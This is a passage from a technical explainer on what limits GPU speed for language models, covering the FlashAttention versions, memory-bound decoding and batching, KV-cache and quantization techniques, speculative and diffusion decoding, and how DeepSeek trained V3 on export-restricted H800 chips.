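Once the tables no longer passed through HBM, other parts of the chip limited the speed. The first FlashAttention reached only 30–50% of an A100's peak in the forward pass, while well-tuned matrix multiplication reaches 80–90%. Dao found two main causes. The softmax step runs on the A100's slower general-purpose units, where each FLOP takes 16 times as long as one in a matrix product. The first version also ran each attention head on one multiprocessor, so a model with 16 heads processing a single long text used only 16 of the A100's 108 multiprocessors.

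FlashAttention-2 postpones the division by the running sum to the end, which removes some of the slow arithmetic, and splits each text across multiprocessors. It reached 230 TFLOP/s, or 73% of peak. It sped up training most on long texts. Without FlashAttention, a model with 2.7 billion weights trained at 149 TFLOP/s per A100 on texts of 2,000 tokens and 80 TFLOP/s on texts of 8,000. With FlashAttention-2, it trained at 205 and 225 TFLOP/s. These figures are somewhat high because Dao's formula counts about twice the attention FLOPs that a language model needs when each token attends only to earlier ones.

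The H100 has 3.2 times the A100's peak compute, but the same code ran only about 1.5 times as fast on it, at 335 TFLOP/s. The code used neither the H100's new matrix instructions nor its ability to do several kinds of work at once. Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues (2024) identified a more basic obstacle in *FlashAttention-3*, the exponentials in the softmax step. A separate unit in each multiprocessor computes them, and it is 256 times slower than the tensor cores. With keys of length 128, attention needs 512 matrix FLOPs per exponential, so the exponentials take half as long as the matrix products. If the GPU does the two steps in sequence, the tensor cores are idle for a third of the time.

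FlashAttention-3 overlaps the softmax with matrix multiplication. One group of threads computes its softmax while another uses the tensor cores, and then they swap. In one test, this raised the speed from 570 TFLOP/s to between 620 and 640. With further overlapping and a separate group of threads for loading data, the best result was 740 TFLOP/s, or 75% of peak. In 8-bit arithmetic, the best result was close to 1,200 TFLOP/s, but this was only about 60% of the 8-bit peak because shorter numbers do not speed up the exponentials in the softmax.

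FlashAttention-3 does not run on the B200 because NVIDIA replaced the H100's matrix instruction with one that writes its results to a new on-chip memory, as the developers of the software library PyTorch explain. Dao and colleagues warned in 2022 that such low-level code might not carry over from one GPU design to the next.

*FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) counts the clock cycles each part of a B200 multiprocessor needs for one 128 by 128 block of scores. The B200's tensor cores do twice as much work per cycle as the H100's, but the exponential unit and the connection to the multiprocessor's own memory are no faster.

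| Part of the chip | Forward pass (cycles) | Backward pass (cycles) |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor cores | 1,024 | 2,560 |
| Reads and writes in the multiprocessor's own memory | 768 | 3,328 |
| Exponential unit | 1,024 | 1,024 |

In the forward pass, the exponentials now take as long as the matrix products, so the tensor cores sit idle whenever the two don't fully overlap. FlashAttention-4 therefore computes 10–25% of the exponentials on the general-purpose units. It splits 2ˣ into a whole power of two, which it writes into the exponent bits, and a fractional power, which it approximates with a short polynomial. The polynomial's largest error is about 600 times that of the hardware exponential unit, but rounding to BF16 adds a much larger error to both, so the results are nearly identical.

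Traffic to the multiprocessor's own memory is the slowest part of the backward pass. FlashAttention-4 uses a new B200 mode in which two groups of threads share one matrix product and each group loads only half of one input. This cuts the time for this traffic from 3,328 cycles to 2,688, about 5% more than the tensor cores take.

| Version | GPU | Best forward speed (TFLOP/s) | Share of 16-bit peak | Bottleneck it addressed |
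|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention (2022) | A100 | not given | 30–50% | HBM bandwidth |
| FlashAttention-2 (2023) | A100 | 230 | 73% | general-purpose arithmetic, idle multiprocessors |
| FlashAttention-3 (2024) | H100 | 740 | 75% | exponential unit |
| FlashAttention-4 (2026) | B200 | 1,613 | 71% | exponential unit, multiprocessor memory |

Each new version of FlashAttention brought attention back to roughly three-quarters of the chip's peak throughput, which the old code could not reach on the H100 and B200. NVIDIA's own library, cuDNN, supported both chips early, so users did not have to wait for the research versions. FlashAttention-4 was still up to 1.3 times as fast as cuDNN 9.13, but later cuDNN releases adopted many of its techniques and closed the gap.

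These speeds are for attention alone. If attention takes a third of a training step, doubling its speed shortens the step by only a sixth.

Improvements on the B200 have since been smaller. Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026), in *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*, report an average gain of 7.3% over FlashAttention-4. With the masking that language models use, their forward pass was 1.5% slower and their backward pass 8% faster. According to *AVO* (2026), a paper on automated search for faster programs, improving on FlashAttention-4 takes deep hardware expertise and repeated profiling. *MpFA* (2026) notes that attention code written for consumer Blackwell cards such as the RTX 5090 cannot fully use Blackwell datacenter chips, which move data to their tensor cores differently.

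Four-bit arithmetic makes the exponentials a bottleneck again. *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026) notes that FP4 speeds up the two matrix products but none of the work between them. At four times their BF16 speed, a B200's tensor cores would finish their part of a block's forward pass in 256 cycles, while the exponential unit would still need 1,024. *FLAMIA* (2026), which presents 4-bit and 8-bit attention code for training, reports that NVIDIA doubled the speed of that unit in the B300, to 32 exponentials per cycle. The B300's tensor cores also run FP4 faster, so they would need about 170 cycles per block, while the exponential unit would need 512.

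## Idle compute in text generation

FlashAttention does little to speed up decode, because the tensor cores are idle most of the time while the GPU reads the weights and the KV cache.

### One user on an H100

Suppose an H100 runs a model with 70 billion weights, such as Llama 3 70B, stored in one byte per weight. Baseten's *GPU Architecture Generations* lists the H100 at 3.35 TB/s of memory bandwidth and 1,979 TFLOP/s of FP8 compute, without sparsity.

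Reading the 70 GB of weights for each token takes 20.9 milliseconds, so one user gets at most 48 tokens per second. At two FLOPs per weight, each token requires 140 billion FLOPs, which take 0.07 milliseconds at peak speed. The GPU therefore uses about 0.3% of its peak compute.

Gholami and colleagues measured this effect by comparing BERT, which reads a whole text in one pass as a model does in prefill, with GPT-2, which writes one token at a time. They ran both on an Intel server processor, with 8-bit numbers and one text at a time. BERT-Base and GPT-2 are about the same size and need about the same number of FLOPs, but GPT-2 took much longer at every text length. It was also slower than BERT-Large, which needs more FLOPs. GPT-2 was slower because its memory traffic was orders of magnitude higher. The gap would probably be wider on a GPU, because a GPU's ridge point is higher than a CPU's.

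Newer models show the same contrast between the two stages. *FengHuang* (Li, Qu et al., 2025), a Microsoft Research report, calculates that Qwen3, a Chinese open-weight model, needs about 100 times as many bytes per FLOP in decode as in prefill.

### Adding users to the batch

As a batch grows, the users' separate KV caches make up more and more of the traffic. The formula in Patel and Singh gives the cache's size in 16-bit numbers:

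cache bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head length × tokens × 2

Llama 3 70B has 80 layers and 8 key-value heads of length 128, so its cache grows by 328 kB per token and reaches 1.34 GB at 4,096 tokens. The shortest possible time for one decode step is then

time per step = (weights + users × cache per user) ÷ memory bandwidth

The table applies this to conversations of 4,096 tokens. Its figures exclude traffic between GPUs and include only the FLOPs from multiplying by the weights.

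| Hardware | Users | Data read per step | Tokens/s per user | Tokens/s per GPU | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One H100 | 1 | 71 GB | 47 | 47 | 0.3% |
| One H100, memory full | 7 | 79 GB | 42 | 295 | 2% |
| One H200 | 1 | 71 GB | 67 | 67 | 0.5% |
| One H200, memory full | 52 | 140 GB | 34 | 1,785 | 13% |
| Eight H100s, memory full | 424 | 639 GB | 42 | 2,220 | 16% |

On a single H100, memory capacity is the first limit on the gain. The weights leave 10 GB free, enough for the caches of seven conversations. Eight H100s can share one copy of the weights, which leaves 570 GB for caches, and each GPU produces 7.5 times as many tokens as it would alone.

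Bandwidth would limit the gain from serving more users at once even if memory capacity were unlimited. Each extra user adds 1.34 GB of cache that the GPU must read at every step, so an H100 cannot produce more than 3.35 TB/s ÷ 1.34 GB, or about 2,500 tokens per second, which uses 18% of its peak compute. It reaches half that rate with 52 users, when their caches together are as large as the weights.

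Memory capacity has become scarcer relative to compute. Li and colleagues find that peak compute per gigabyte of memory rose about 34-fold from the V100 to the GB200, a Blackwell superchip. Over a similar period, the FLOPs a model needs per token relative to its size in memory fell roughly tenfold, mainly because developers adopted mixture-of-experts models.

In *Mind the Memory Gap*, Recasens, Agullo and colleagues (2025) measured where batching stops helping. They ran four models with 1.3 to 13 billion weights on an H100 with 64 GB of memory. One, Meta's OPT-2.7B, produced 225 tokens per second for a single request and 7,607 for a batch of 256, a 34-fold gain. Total time barely changed up to 32 requests and then grew in proportion to batch size.

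Profiling contradicted earlier researchers' assumption that the GPU becomes compute-bound at that point. At the largest batches, attention used more than 90% of the GPU's memory read bandwidth but less than 4% of its peak 32-bit arithmetic throughput. In the smallest model, attention's share of the generation step's time grew from about 5% to over 40%, while the share spent multiplying by the weights fell from about 50% to under 10%.

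Larger batches also make each user wait longer. With a batch of 96, the smallest model reached 83% of its maximum throughput using only 16% of the cache space, and each token took 14 milliseconds instead of 74. The trade-off was larger in one configuration in SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* (2026), where raising the speed per user from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut each GPU's throughput from about 5,900 to 200.

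### Utilisation measured on Hopper GPUs

The September 2026 study *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* looked for causes of idle compute other than bandwidth. Researchers at KTH in Stockholm used an H100 NVL, which has 94 GB of memory and 3.9 TB/s of memory bandwidth. They ran three dense models with 8 to 32 billion weights and one mixture of experts with 30 billion, all in 16-bit precision. Contexts ranged from about 1,000 to 16,000 tokens, and batches from one to eight. For each of 104 combinations, they read the chip's hardware counters separately for every kind of kernel.

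| Average compute throughput, share of peak | Prefill | Prefill, prompt mostly cached | Decode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products with the weights | 92% | 25% | 9% |
| Attention | 56% | 27% | 11% |
| Experts in the mixture of experts | 32% | 30% | 21% |

The middle column describes a chat in which the GPU has already processed the earlier turns and processes only the newest tokens. This prefill requires few multiplications and behaves much like decode.

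Memory explains most of the low figures in the last column. In decode, waits for data from memory made up 70–84% of the time that threads in the weight products were stalled, against 19–36% in ordinary prefill. But the KTH team also found losses that faster memory would not remove:

- The H100's 16-bit matrix instruction always processes 64 rows. A decode step has one row per user, so the GPU fills the rest with zeros. With eight users, only 12.5% of the rows hold real data, and the counters record the zeros as work.
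- The GPU divides a matrix product into blocks and hands them to its 132 multiprocessors. Llama 3 8B's product for queries, keys and values makes 96 blocks, which leaves 36 multiprocessors idle. The team searched NVIDIA's library for a division that fills the chip and found none, because 132 is a multiple of 11 and the library's tile sizes are powers of two.
- Starting each kernel takes time. At an assumed 5 microseconds per launch, starting kernels would take up about 30% of a decode step for Llama 3 8B.

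These losses matter little for a single user. With a context of 8,190 tokens, Llama 3 8B took 5.5 milliseconds per token, and reading its weights and cache at 3.9 TB/s takes 4.4 milliseconds. Removing every other delay would save at most a fifth of the time, so the 30% estimate for launches is probably too high.

Delays other than memory reads matter more with 32 users. The time per token fell to 1.52 milliseconds, so a step for all 32 users took 49 milliseconds, while the reads alone need only 13 milliseconds. The GPU therefore ran at about a quarter of the speed that its bandwidth allows. The profile suggests that the attention code is responsible, because its threads waited mostly for each other rather than for memory.

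The KTH team estimates that the weight products become compute-bound at 25 to 49 users, far below the chip's ridge point of about 214 vectors in 16-bit arithmetic. The difference probably arises because the counters include multiplication by rows of zeros, so a GPU that multiplies 32 real rows and 32 rows of zeros looks twice as busy as it is. The team's clearest case of such a crossover, Qwen3-14B with 32 users and 16,384 tokens each, is also doubtful. By the study's formula, the caches would take up 86 GB, which would not fit in 94 GB of memory alongside 30 GB of weights, so the requests probably shared part of their cache or ran in smaller groups.

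### The H100 against the H200

The H200 is essentially an H100 with larger and faster memory, so comparing the two nearly isolates the effect of memory. Both chips have run Llama 2 70B in MLPerf Inference, a benchmark in which companies submit results under common rules. The table gives tokens per second for servers with eight GPUs. In the offline test, all requests arrive at once. In the server test, they arrive over time and must meet a latency limit.

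| MLPerf round | GPU and power limit | Offline | Server |
|---|---|---|---|
| v4.0 (2024) | H100, 700 W | 21,806 | 20,556 |
| v4.0 (2024) | H200, 1,000 W | 31,712 | 29,526 |
| v4.1 (2024) | H200, 700 W | 31,303 | 30,128 |
| v4.1 (2024) | H200, 1,000 W | 34,864 | 32,790 |
| v5.0 (2025) | H100, 700 W | 31,306 | 31,106 |
| v5.0 (2025) | H200, 700 W | 34,988 | 33,071 |

The v4.0 figures come from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Hopper H200 breaks MLPerf benchmark record with TensorRT*, which appears to have swapped the offline and server labels. The later figures come from Wccftech.

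In MLPerf Inference v4.0, the H200 was 43–45% faster than the H100, close to its 43% advantage in bandwidth. The match is a coincidence, because the H200 was also using 300 watts more. NVIDIA reports that the H200 was at most 28% faster when both used 700 watts. Part of that lead came from memory capacity, because the H200 could hold the whole model, while the H100 servers had to split it across GPUs and exchange partial results.

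A year later the lead at equal power had shrunk to 12% offline and 6% in the server test. According to NVIDIA's *Speed Demon*, better software had made the H100 1.5 times as fast on this benchmark. The H200 also ran about 10% faster with more power, which speeds up the processor but not the memory. A memory-bound program would have gained little from that, so these runs were probably compute-bound for much of the time, as NVIDIA says.

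With large batches, each H100 in v5.0 of the benchmark generated about 3,900 tokens per second. The matrix multiplications with the weights alone used 28% of the GPU's peak FP8 compute, about 80 times the share that a single user can reach. The benchmark's texts are shorter than 4,096 tokens, so the caches take up less bandwidth than in the earlier calculation.

### Memory latency

Memory latency, a separate limit from bandwidth, is the delay between a request for data and the arrival of the first byte. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, put HBM's read latency at 10–100 nanoseconds. At 100 nanoseconds, an H100 needs requests for about 335 kB under way at all times to use its full bandwidth, and Rubin, at 20.5 TB/s, would need about 2 MB. A large matrix product can request data far in advance, but a short operation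 has too little data to do so, and the next operation often needs its result before it can start.

Decode at high speed consists mostly of short operations. SemiAnalysis examines GLM-5, a mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on a server with eight B200 GPUs. At 4-bit precision, the model reads about 21 GB per token and the server's memory delivers 64 TB/s, so one user could in theory get 3,047 tokens per second. The best result with conventional software was 256 tokens per second. SemiAnalysis attributes the gap to latency, writing that memory latency "has not improved at all" while bandwidth has risen with each GPU generation.

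That explanation combines slow memory with slow software. TileRT, an inference program, compiles the model's whole decode loop into one kernel that stays on the GPU. This avoids the delay of starting thousands of kernels. TileRT also loads data for one operation while computing another, and passes intermediate results through on-chip memory. On eight B200s it reached 494 tokens per second with 8-bit weights, about a third of the 1,520 that memory bandwidth allows for weights of that size. Since the memory chips were the same, much of the gap must have come from launching and synchronising kernels.

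TileRT's speed comes with major drawbacks. When tested, it served only one request at a time on eight GPUs. With 8,000-token prompts, it processed 160 tokens per second per GPU and delivered 340 tokens per second to its user, while a rack of newer GPUs processed 240 per GPU and delivered 154 to each of 12 users. Developers must also rework much of the program for each new model design.

Cerebras avoids the problem with a processor the size of a whole silicon wafer. SemiAnalysis lists it with 44 GB of on-chip memory and 21,000 TB/s of bandwidth, so a 70 GB model does not fit on one wafer. Ma and Patterson note that both Cerebras and Groq, another maker of chips with large on-chip memories, had to add external memory when language models became too large for their chips.

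Splitting a model across chips adds another source of latency. During decode, the chips exchange many small messages, so the delay before each message arrives matters more than the bandwidth of the link.

### Sharing keys and values

Developers have shrunk the KV cache by changing attention. In the original transformer, each attention head computes its own queries, keys and values. In multi-query attention, all the query heads share a single set of keys and values. Grouped-query attention is a compromise that divides the query heads into groups and gives each group one set. Llama 3 70B has 64 query heads in eight groups, so its cache is an eighth of the size it would be if each head had its own keys and values.

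With separate keys and values for every head, a conversation of 4,096 tokens would need 10.7 GB of cache, and the H100 in the example could not hold one. With multi-query attention it would need 0.17 GB, so the H100 could hold 59 conversations instead of 7 and produce about 2,500 tokens per second instead of 295. According to Patel and Singh, multi-query attention reduces quality somewhat, while grouped-query attention preserves most of the quality and has become the default in several model families. Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced, compresses the cache further.

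Sharing also lets the GPU do more arithmetic per byte it reads. In Llama 3 70B, eight query heads use each number in the cache, which raises attention's intensity in 16-bit numbers from 1 FLOP per byte to 8. That is still far below the H100's ridge point, but sharing may explain why the two profiling studies disagree about attention. Recasens and colleagues found that attention saturated the memory in models without shared keys, while the KTH team found that it did not in models where four to eight query heads share each key. The KTH team also used newer attention code and a GPU with more than twice the bandwidth, which may have contributed to the difference.

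### Smaller weights

At 4 bits per weight, the 70-billion-weight model takes up 35 GB instead of 70. A single user's limit rises from 47 to 92 tokens per second, and the H100 has room for 33 conversations, which together could get about 1,400 tokens per second. Halving the memory used by the weights raises the total almost fivefold because the freed memory lets the GPU serve more users.

Patel and Singh describe two common methods for quantising a trained model, or rounding its weights. GPTQ rounds weights to 3 or 4 bits while correcting for the errors this causes, and can process a model with 175 billion weights in a few GPU-hours. AWQ limits the rounding error in the small share of weights that matter most. Both methods round only the weights, so the GPU can expand them and do the arithmetic in 16 bits, which adds little time when the tensor cores would otherwise be idle. Rounding layer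 outputs as well is harder, because large models produce a few values about 100 times the usual size. Gholami and colleagues consider 4-bit inference relatively easy with little loss of accuracy, but think using fewer bits is still difficult.

NVIDIA's MLPerf entries include a rare use of the sparsity feature in its GPUs' tensor cores. Its engineers set weights in Llama 2 70B to zero in the required pattern, which made the model 37% smaller. The model and its caches then fit on one H100, and offline throughput rose by 33%. The model met the benchmark's strictest accuracy target but wrote shorter answers.

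### Separate machines for prefill and decode

A GPU that handles both prefill and decode has to interrupt its users' answers whenever a long prompt arrives. Many companies therefore run the two stages on separate groups of GPUs and send the KV cache between them. They can then choose the batch size, software and chip for each stage. NVIDIA has announced a separate Rubin chip, the CPX, for compute-bound work such as prefill, according to Baseten. SemiAnalysis reports that Xiaomi and Z.ai use TileRT only for decode in their premium fast services and run prefill on conventional software.

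Transferring the 1.34 GB cache of a 4,096-token conversation over a 400-gigabit network link takes about 27 milliseconds, slightly more than one decode step, and a 128,000-token cache takes almost a second.

The gain from moving prefill elsewhere depends on how much of the work is prefill. In tests by Recasens and colleagues, with prompts of 161 tokens and answers of 338, prefill took at most 5% of the time, so moving it would have freed little GPU time. They instead tried cutting prompts into pieces and adding them to decode batches on the same GPU. This raised throughput by 8% for one model and 12% for another, and shortened the wait between tokens by 11–13%.

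Coding agents may weaken the case for a separate prefill group. Their prompts are long but mostly repeat earlier turns. In a benchmark that SemiAnalysis built from real agent sessions, the median prompt has 140,000 tokens, and a perfect cache could supply about 99% of them. The KTH measurements suggest that GPUs processing the remaining tokens would sit idle much as they do in decode. The KTH team therefore recommends scheduling these mostly cached requests separately from prompts that are new to the GPU.

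### Speculative decoding

The remaining methods leave the weights and cache as they are and use the idle tensor cores. In speculative decoding, a small draft model writes a few tokens, and the large model then checks all of them in a single pass:

1. The draft model proposes k tokens one after another, which is quick because it has few weights to read.
2. The large model processes all k tokens together, as in prefill, and computes what it would have written at each position.
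3. The software keeps the draft up to the first token that the large model rejects, and replaces that token with the large model's own choice. If the large model accepts the whole draft, its pass supplies one extra token.

The output has the same quality as the large model's, because the acceptance rule never lets through a token that would change the large model's probabilities. If it accepts each draft token with probability a, one round yields on average

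tokens per round = (1 − a^(k+1)) ÷ (1 − a)

Suppose the 70-billion-weight model is paired with a draft model with 3 billion weights. A round with four draft tokens requires reading 4 × 3 + 70 = 82 GB of weights, which takes an H100 24.5 milliseconds.

| Acceptance probability | Draft tokens per round | Tokens kept per round | Tokens/s, one user |
|---|---|---|---|
| No draft | 0 | 1 | 48 |
| 50% | 4 | 1.9 | 79 |
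| 50% | 8 | 2.0 | 71 |
| 80% | 4 | 3.4 | 137 |
| 80% | 8 | 4.3 | 154 |

Longer drafts help only if the draft model guesses well. The speedup in real use is similar to that in the table. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2023), which described the method, reported a two- to threefold speedup on a model with 11 billion weights.

Speculative decoding has an advantage over batching because all the draft tokens share one answer's KV cache, which the large model reads once for the whole draft. The KTH team recommends speculative decoding for a different reason, though it did not time the method. Eight users with eight draft tokens each would fill all 64 rows of the H100's matrix instruction.

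Speculative decoding wastes some arithmetic. At 80% acceptance with four draft tokens, the large model processes five positions to keep 3.4 tokens on average, so it does about 1.5 times as many FLOPs per token. That hardly matters when the GPU is running at 0.3% of its peak FLOPs. On a server that already runs close to compute-bound, as in the MLPerf tests, the extra FLOPs would take capacity away from other users. The draft model and its cache also take up memory that could have held more conversations.

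### Diffusion language models

A diffusion language model starts from a block of blanks or random tokens and improves all of them in parallel over several rounds. The GPU reads the weights once per round, so it reads fewer bytes per token than it would when writing one token at a time, as long as there are fewer rounds than tokens in the block.

If the 70-billion-weight model worked this way and wrote 256 tokens in 32 rounds, the H100 would read 2.24 TB from memory, which would take 0.67 seconds. One user would get about 380 tokens per second, eight times the limit for ordinary decode. The arithmetic would take 0.58 seconds at peak speed, so the tensor cores would be busy for most of that time.

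Ma and Patterson name diffusion as the only recent trend in language models that needs more compute but not more memory or faster links. They consider compute relatively easy to supply, but they give no measurements. *Mercury* (Inception Labs, 2025) reports 1,109 tokens per second on an H100 for the smaller of two diffusion models that write code. The company said their quality was comparable to that of other fast models. The Mercury models probably have far fewer than 70 billion weights, so their speed is not directly comparable with the figures above.

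Diffusion would raise the cost per token for a provider with enough users to fill its batches. In the example, each token takes 32 times as many FLOPs as in ordinary decode. Adding a second user would make the H100 compute-bound, and its total output could not exceed about 440 tokens per second at any batch size. Ordinary decode reached about 3,900 tokens per second per H100 in MLPerf. Diffusion therefore suits services in which a few users pay for very fast answers.

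## DeepSeek-V3 and the restricted H800 chip

The Chinese company DeepSeek released the language model V3 in December 2024. It had trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that NVIDIA made for the Chinese market. V3 is a mixture of experts with 671 billion weights, of which 37 billion are active for each token. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the full training took 2.788 million GPU-hours, and V3 performed better than other open models and about as well as closed models such as GPT-4o.

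### What the H800 lacked

In October 2022, the US government restricted exports to China of chips that combined high peak compute with fast links to other chips. NVIDIA designed the H800 to comply. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek engineers on hardware and model design, reports that the H800's NVLink connection carries 400 GB/s instead of the H100's 900 GB/s. The H800 also has less 64-bit compute, which hardly matters for AI. In October 2023, the US extended the restrictions to the H800.

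The H800 is otherwise very similar to the H100. Zhao and colleagues report that each GPU sustained 385 TFLOP/s while training V3, or 38.9% of its 16-bit peak, which implies the same 989 TFLOP/s peak as the H100. The H800 can do about 2,500 FLOPs in the time it takes to exchange one byte over NVLink, compared with about 1,100 for the H100. Its NVLink is also slower than that of the A100 from 2020.

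The export rules also limited the number of chips DeepSeek used. Its network design could have connected up to 16,384 GPUs, but it deployed only slightly more than 2,000, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to "policy and regulatory constraints". DeepSeek therefore faced greater shortages of total compute and interconnect bandwidth than companies with H100s did. Like every GPU user, it also faced the shortage of memory bandwidth that slows decode.

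### Mixture of experts and compute per token

A transformer layer consists of an attention step and a feed-forward network, which holds most of the weights. In 58 of its 61 layers, V3 replaces the feed-forward network with 256 smaller ones, called experts, and a shared expert that processes every token. Each token passes through such a layer as follows:

1. The model compares the token's vector with a learned vector for each expert, which gives every expert a score.
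2. It selects the eight experts with the highest scores.
3. The GPUs send the token to wherever those experts are stored, and each expert computes an output.
4. The model adds up the outputs, weighted by the scores, together with the shared expert's output.

Each expert has 44 million weights. The experts account for about 656 billion of V3's weights, but processing a token uses only about 23 billion of them.

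Zhao and colleagues report that training DeepSeek-V3 takes about 250 billion FLOPs per token. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, a dense model (one that uses all its weights for every token), takes 394 billion, and Meta's dense Llama 3.1 405B takes 2,448 billion. A dense model with V3's 671 billion weights would take about 4,000 billion.

The scheme wastes compute if the model sends more tokens to some experts than to others, because the GPUs that hold the busy experts become overloaded while the rest wait. Earlier models added a penalty for imbalance to the training loss, but a large penalty makes the model worse. V3 instead adds a small bias to each expert's score when it selects the top eight. After each training step, the software lowers the bias of overloaded experts by 0.001 and raises the bias of underused ones by the same amount. The bias affects only the selection, so the original scores still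 weight the outputs.

Mixture of experts makes it harder to build large batches in decode, because each expert receives only 8 of every 256 tokens on average. A batch of 32 users gives each expert about one token, so the server would have to decode about 8,200 conversations together to give each expert 256. DeepSeek serves V3's decode stage on groups of at least 320 GPUs, with one expert on each. The batch per expert usually stays within 256 tokens, and the DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report identifies memory access as the bottleneck. This is expected from the roofline model, since 256 is below the H800's ridge point of about 295 vectors.

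### Overlapped communication and compute

Mixture of experts increases traffic between GPUs, which is the H800's main weakness. During training, DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over 64 GPUs in eight servers. Each token had to travel to its experts and back in every mixture-of-experts layer, and the backward pass repeated the trips. The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report estimates that communication would have taken about as long as computation, so a GPU that did them in turn would have spent about half its time on communication.

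DeepSeek's solution was a scheduling method called DualPipe. It splits the layers among 16 groups of GPUs, and each group passes its results to the next. Within each group, DualPipe divides the work into computing attention, sending tokens to the experts, running the experts and returning the results. It then pairs the forward pass of one batch with the backward pass of another, so that the links carry data for one batch while the tensor cores compute attention or experts for the other. DualPipe feeds batches into the pipeline from both ends so that each GPU always has both forward and backward work.

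Perfectly overlapping communication and computation halves the total time if they take equally long. DeepSeek says it overlapped nearly all the communication this way. Zhao and colleagues break down a 19.9-second training step, of which 14 seconds were overlapped forward and backward passes and 2.1 seconds were gaps in which GPUs waited for the pipeline to fill or empty.

The overlap also uses up compute. DeepSeek reserved 20 of each H800's 132 multiprocessors for moving data, which left the tensor cores in those 20 almost idle. The company asked chip makers to build separate hardware for this task.

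DeepSeek also changed the model to reduce the traffic. InfiniBand, the network between servers, carries 50 GB/s per GPU, while an H800's NVLink achieves about 160 GB/s in one direction within a server. V3 therefore limits each token to experts on at most four of the eight servers. The token crosses InfiniBand once per server, and NVLink passes copies to the other GPUs there. Eight experts chosen at random would be on 5.3 servers on average, so the limit cuts InfiniBand traffic by about a quarter or more. Computation and communication already took about equal time, so unrestricted routing would probably have left traffic that DualPipe could not overlap with computation.

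The slow links also led DeepSeek to avoid tensor parallelism during training. This common method splits each matrix across GPUs, which must then exchange partial results in every layer.

Even with these measures, the network limits how fast V3 can generate text. Zhao and colleagues calculate that if each GPU holds one expert and processes 32 tokens at a time, sending the tokens out and back over InfiniBand takes 121 microseconds per layer. Two overlapping batches share the link, so a token needs at least 14.8 milliseconds to pass through all 61 layers. That allows at most 67 tokens per second per user, even if the arithmetic adds no time.

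### Multi-head latent attention

DeepSeek developed multi-head latent attention for V2, its previous model, to shrink the KV cache. Unlike grouped-query attention, it lets each head keep its own keys and values but stores them in compressed form:

1. The model multiplies each token's vector of 7,168 numbers by a learned matrix, which reduces it to a latent vector of 512 numbers.
2. It computes a separate key of 64 numbers that records the token's position and that all heads share.
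3. It stores only these 576 numbers in the cache.
4. When a head needs its key or value for an earlier token, it can obtain it by multiplying the latent vector by that head's own matrix.

With 128 heads of length 128, standard attention would store 32,768 numbers per token in each layer, 57 times as many as V3 does. The table's cache sizes are for 16-bit numbers and come from Zhao and colleagues, except the row for standard attention, which is calculated from V3's dimensions.

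| Model | Attention | Cache per token | Cache per token and layer | Cache for 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | latent | 70 kB | 1.2 kB | 9 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3, hypothetical | standard | 4,000 kB | 66 kB | 512 GB |
| Qwen2.5 72B | grouped-query | 328 kB | 4.1 kB | 42 GB |
| Llama 3.1 405B | grouped-query | 516 kB | 4.1 kB | 66 GB |

V3's cache per token is 4.7 times smaller than Qwen's and 7.3 times smaller than Llama's. This is partly because V3 has fewer layers, 61 compared with Qwen's 80 and Llama's 126. Per layer, its cache is 3.6 times smaller than either model's.

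During decode, the GPU can avoid rebuilding every key and value, which would take a lot of arithmetic. It multiplies each query by a head's matrix once, instead of transforming every cached token, and compares the result with the latent vectors. This gives the same scores as rebuilding the keys. Each head then works with vectors of 512 numbers instead of 128, so attention needs about four times as many FLOPs per cached token as standard attention, but the GPU reads 57 times fewer bytes.

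By this count, V3's attention performs about 240 FLOPs per byte during decode, compared with 1 for standard attention and 8 for Llama 3 70B. That is close to the H800's ridge point, so decode can use tensor cores that it normally leaves idle.

Latent attention's effect on quality is less clear. The V3 report describes its performance as comparable to that of standard attention, while *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes it as better. *Towards Economical Inference* (2025), which converts other models to latent attention, attributes the lower quality of multi-query and grouped-query attention to the weights they remove. Latent attention keeps separate matrices for each head, which may explain why it loses less quality.

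### 8-bit training

DeepSeek ran most of V3's matrix products in FP8, which doubles the H800's peak compute relative to BF16 and halves the memory needed to store layer outputs. Sending tokens to their experts in FP8 also halved that traffic. According to Zhao and colleagues, no one had trained a large open model in FP8 before V3. DeepSeek first tested the method on two smaller mixture-of-experts models with about 16 and 230 billion weights. After roughly a trillion training tokens, the loss was within 0.25% of the loss with BF16.

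To train V3 in FP8, DeepSeek had to work around a weakness of all Hopper GPUs. When their tensor cores add up FP8 products, they keep only about 14 bits of the running total. In a DeepSeek test with random matrices, where each result was the sum of 4,096 products, the largest error was nearly 2%. V3's software therefore moves the partial sums to the general-purpose units after every 128 products and continues the addition in FP32. It also gives every group of 128 layer outputs its own scaling factor, which makes the FP8 format E4M3 accurate enough for all tensors, including the gradients.

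DeepSeek abandoned another number format, LogFMT, because the H800 computes logarithms and exponentials too slowly. LogFMT stores the logarithms of numbers, and training a model of about 7 billion weights was more accurate with 8-bit LogFMT than with either FP8 format. But converting the numbers during communication would have added 50–100% to the time.

### Multi-token prediction

V3 has one extra module, a single transformer layer, that learns to predict one token further ahead than the main model. At each position, the module combines the main model's final vector with the embedding of the next token and uses the result to predict the token after that. Its prediction error is added to the training loss with a weight of 0.3, later reduced to 0.1. DeepSeek added the module mainly to improve the model, and reports better benchmark scores with the extra objective.

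The module can serve as the draft model for speculative decoding, proposing one token per round. Zhao and colleagues report that V3 accepts 80–90% of these proposals, which raises the speed for each user 1.8-fold. This matches the formula for speculative decoding, which gives 1.8 tokens per round for a single draft token with 80% acceptance. The module adds little overhead because the GPU reads only one additional layer instead of a separate model.

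Multi-token prediction also doubles the number of tokens each expert receives, so the GPU does more arithmetic for each weight it reads, but total throughput falls slightly.

### What the GPU-hour figure leaves out

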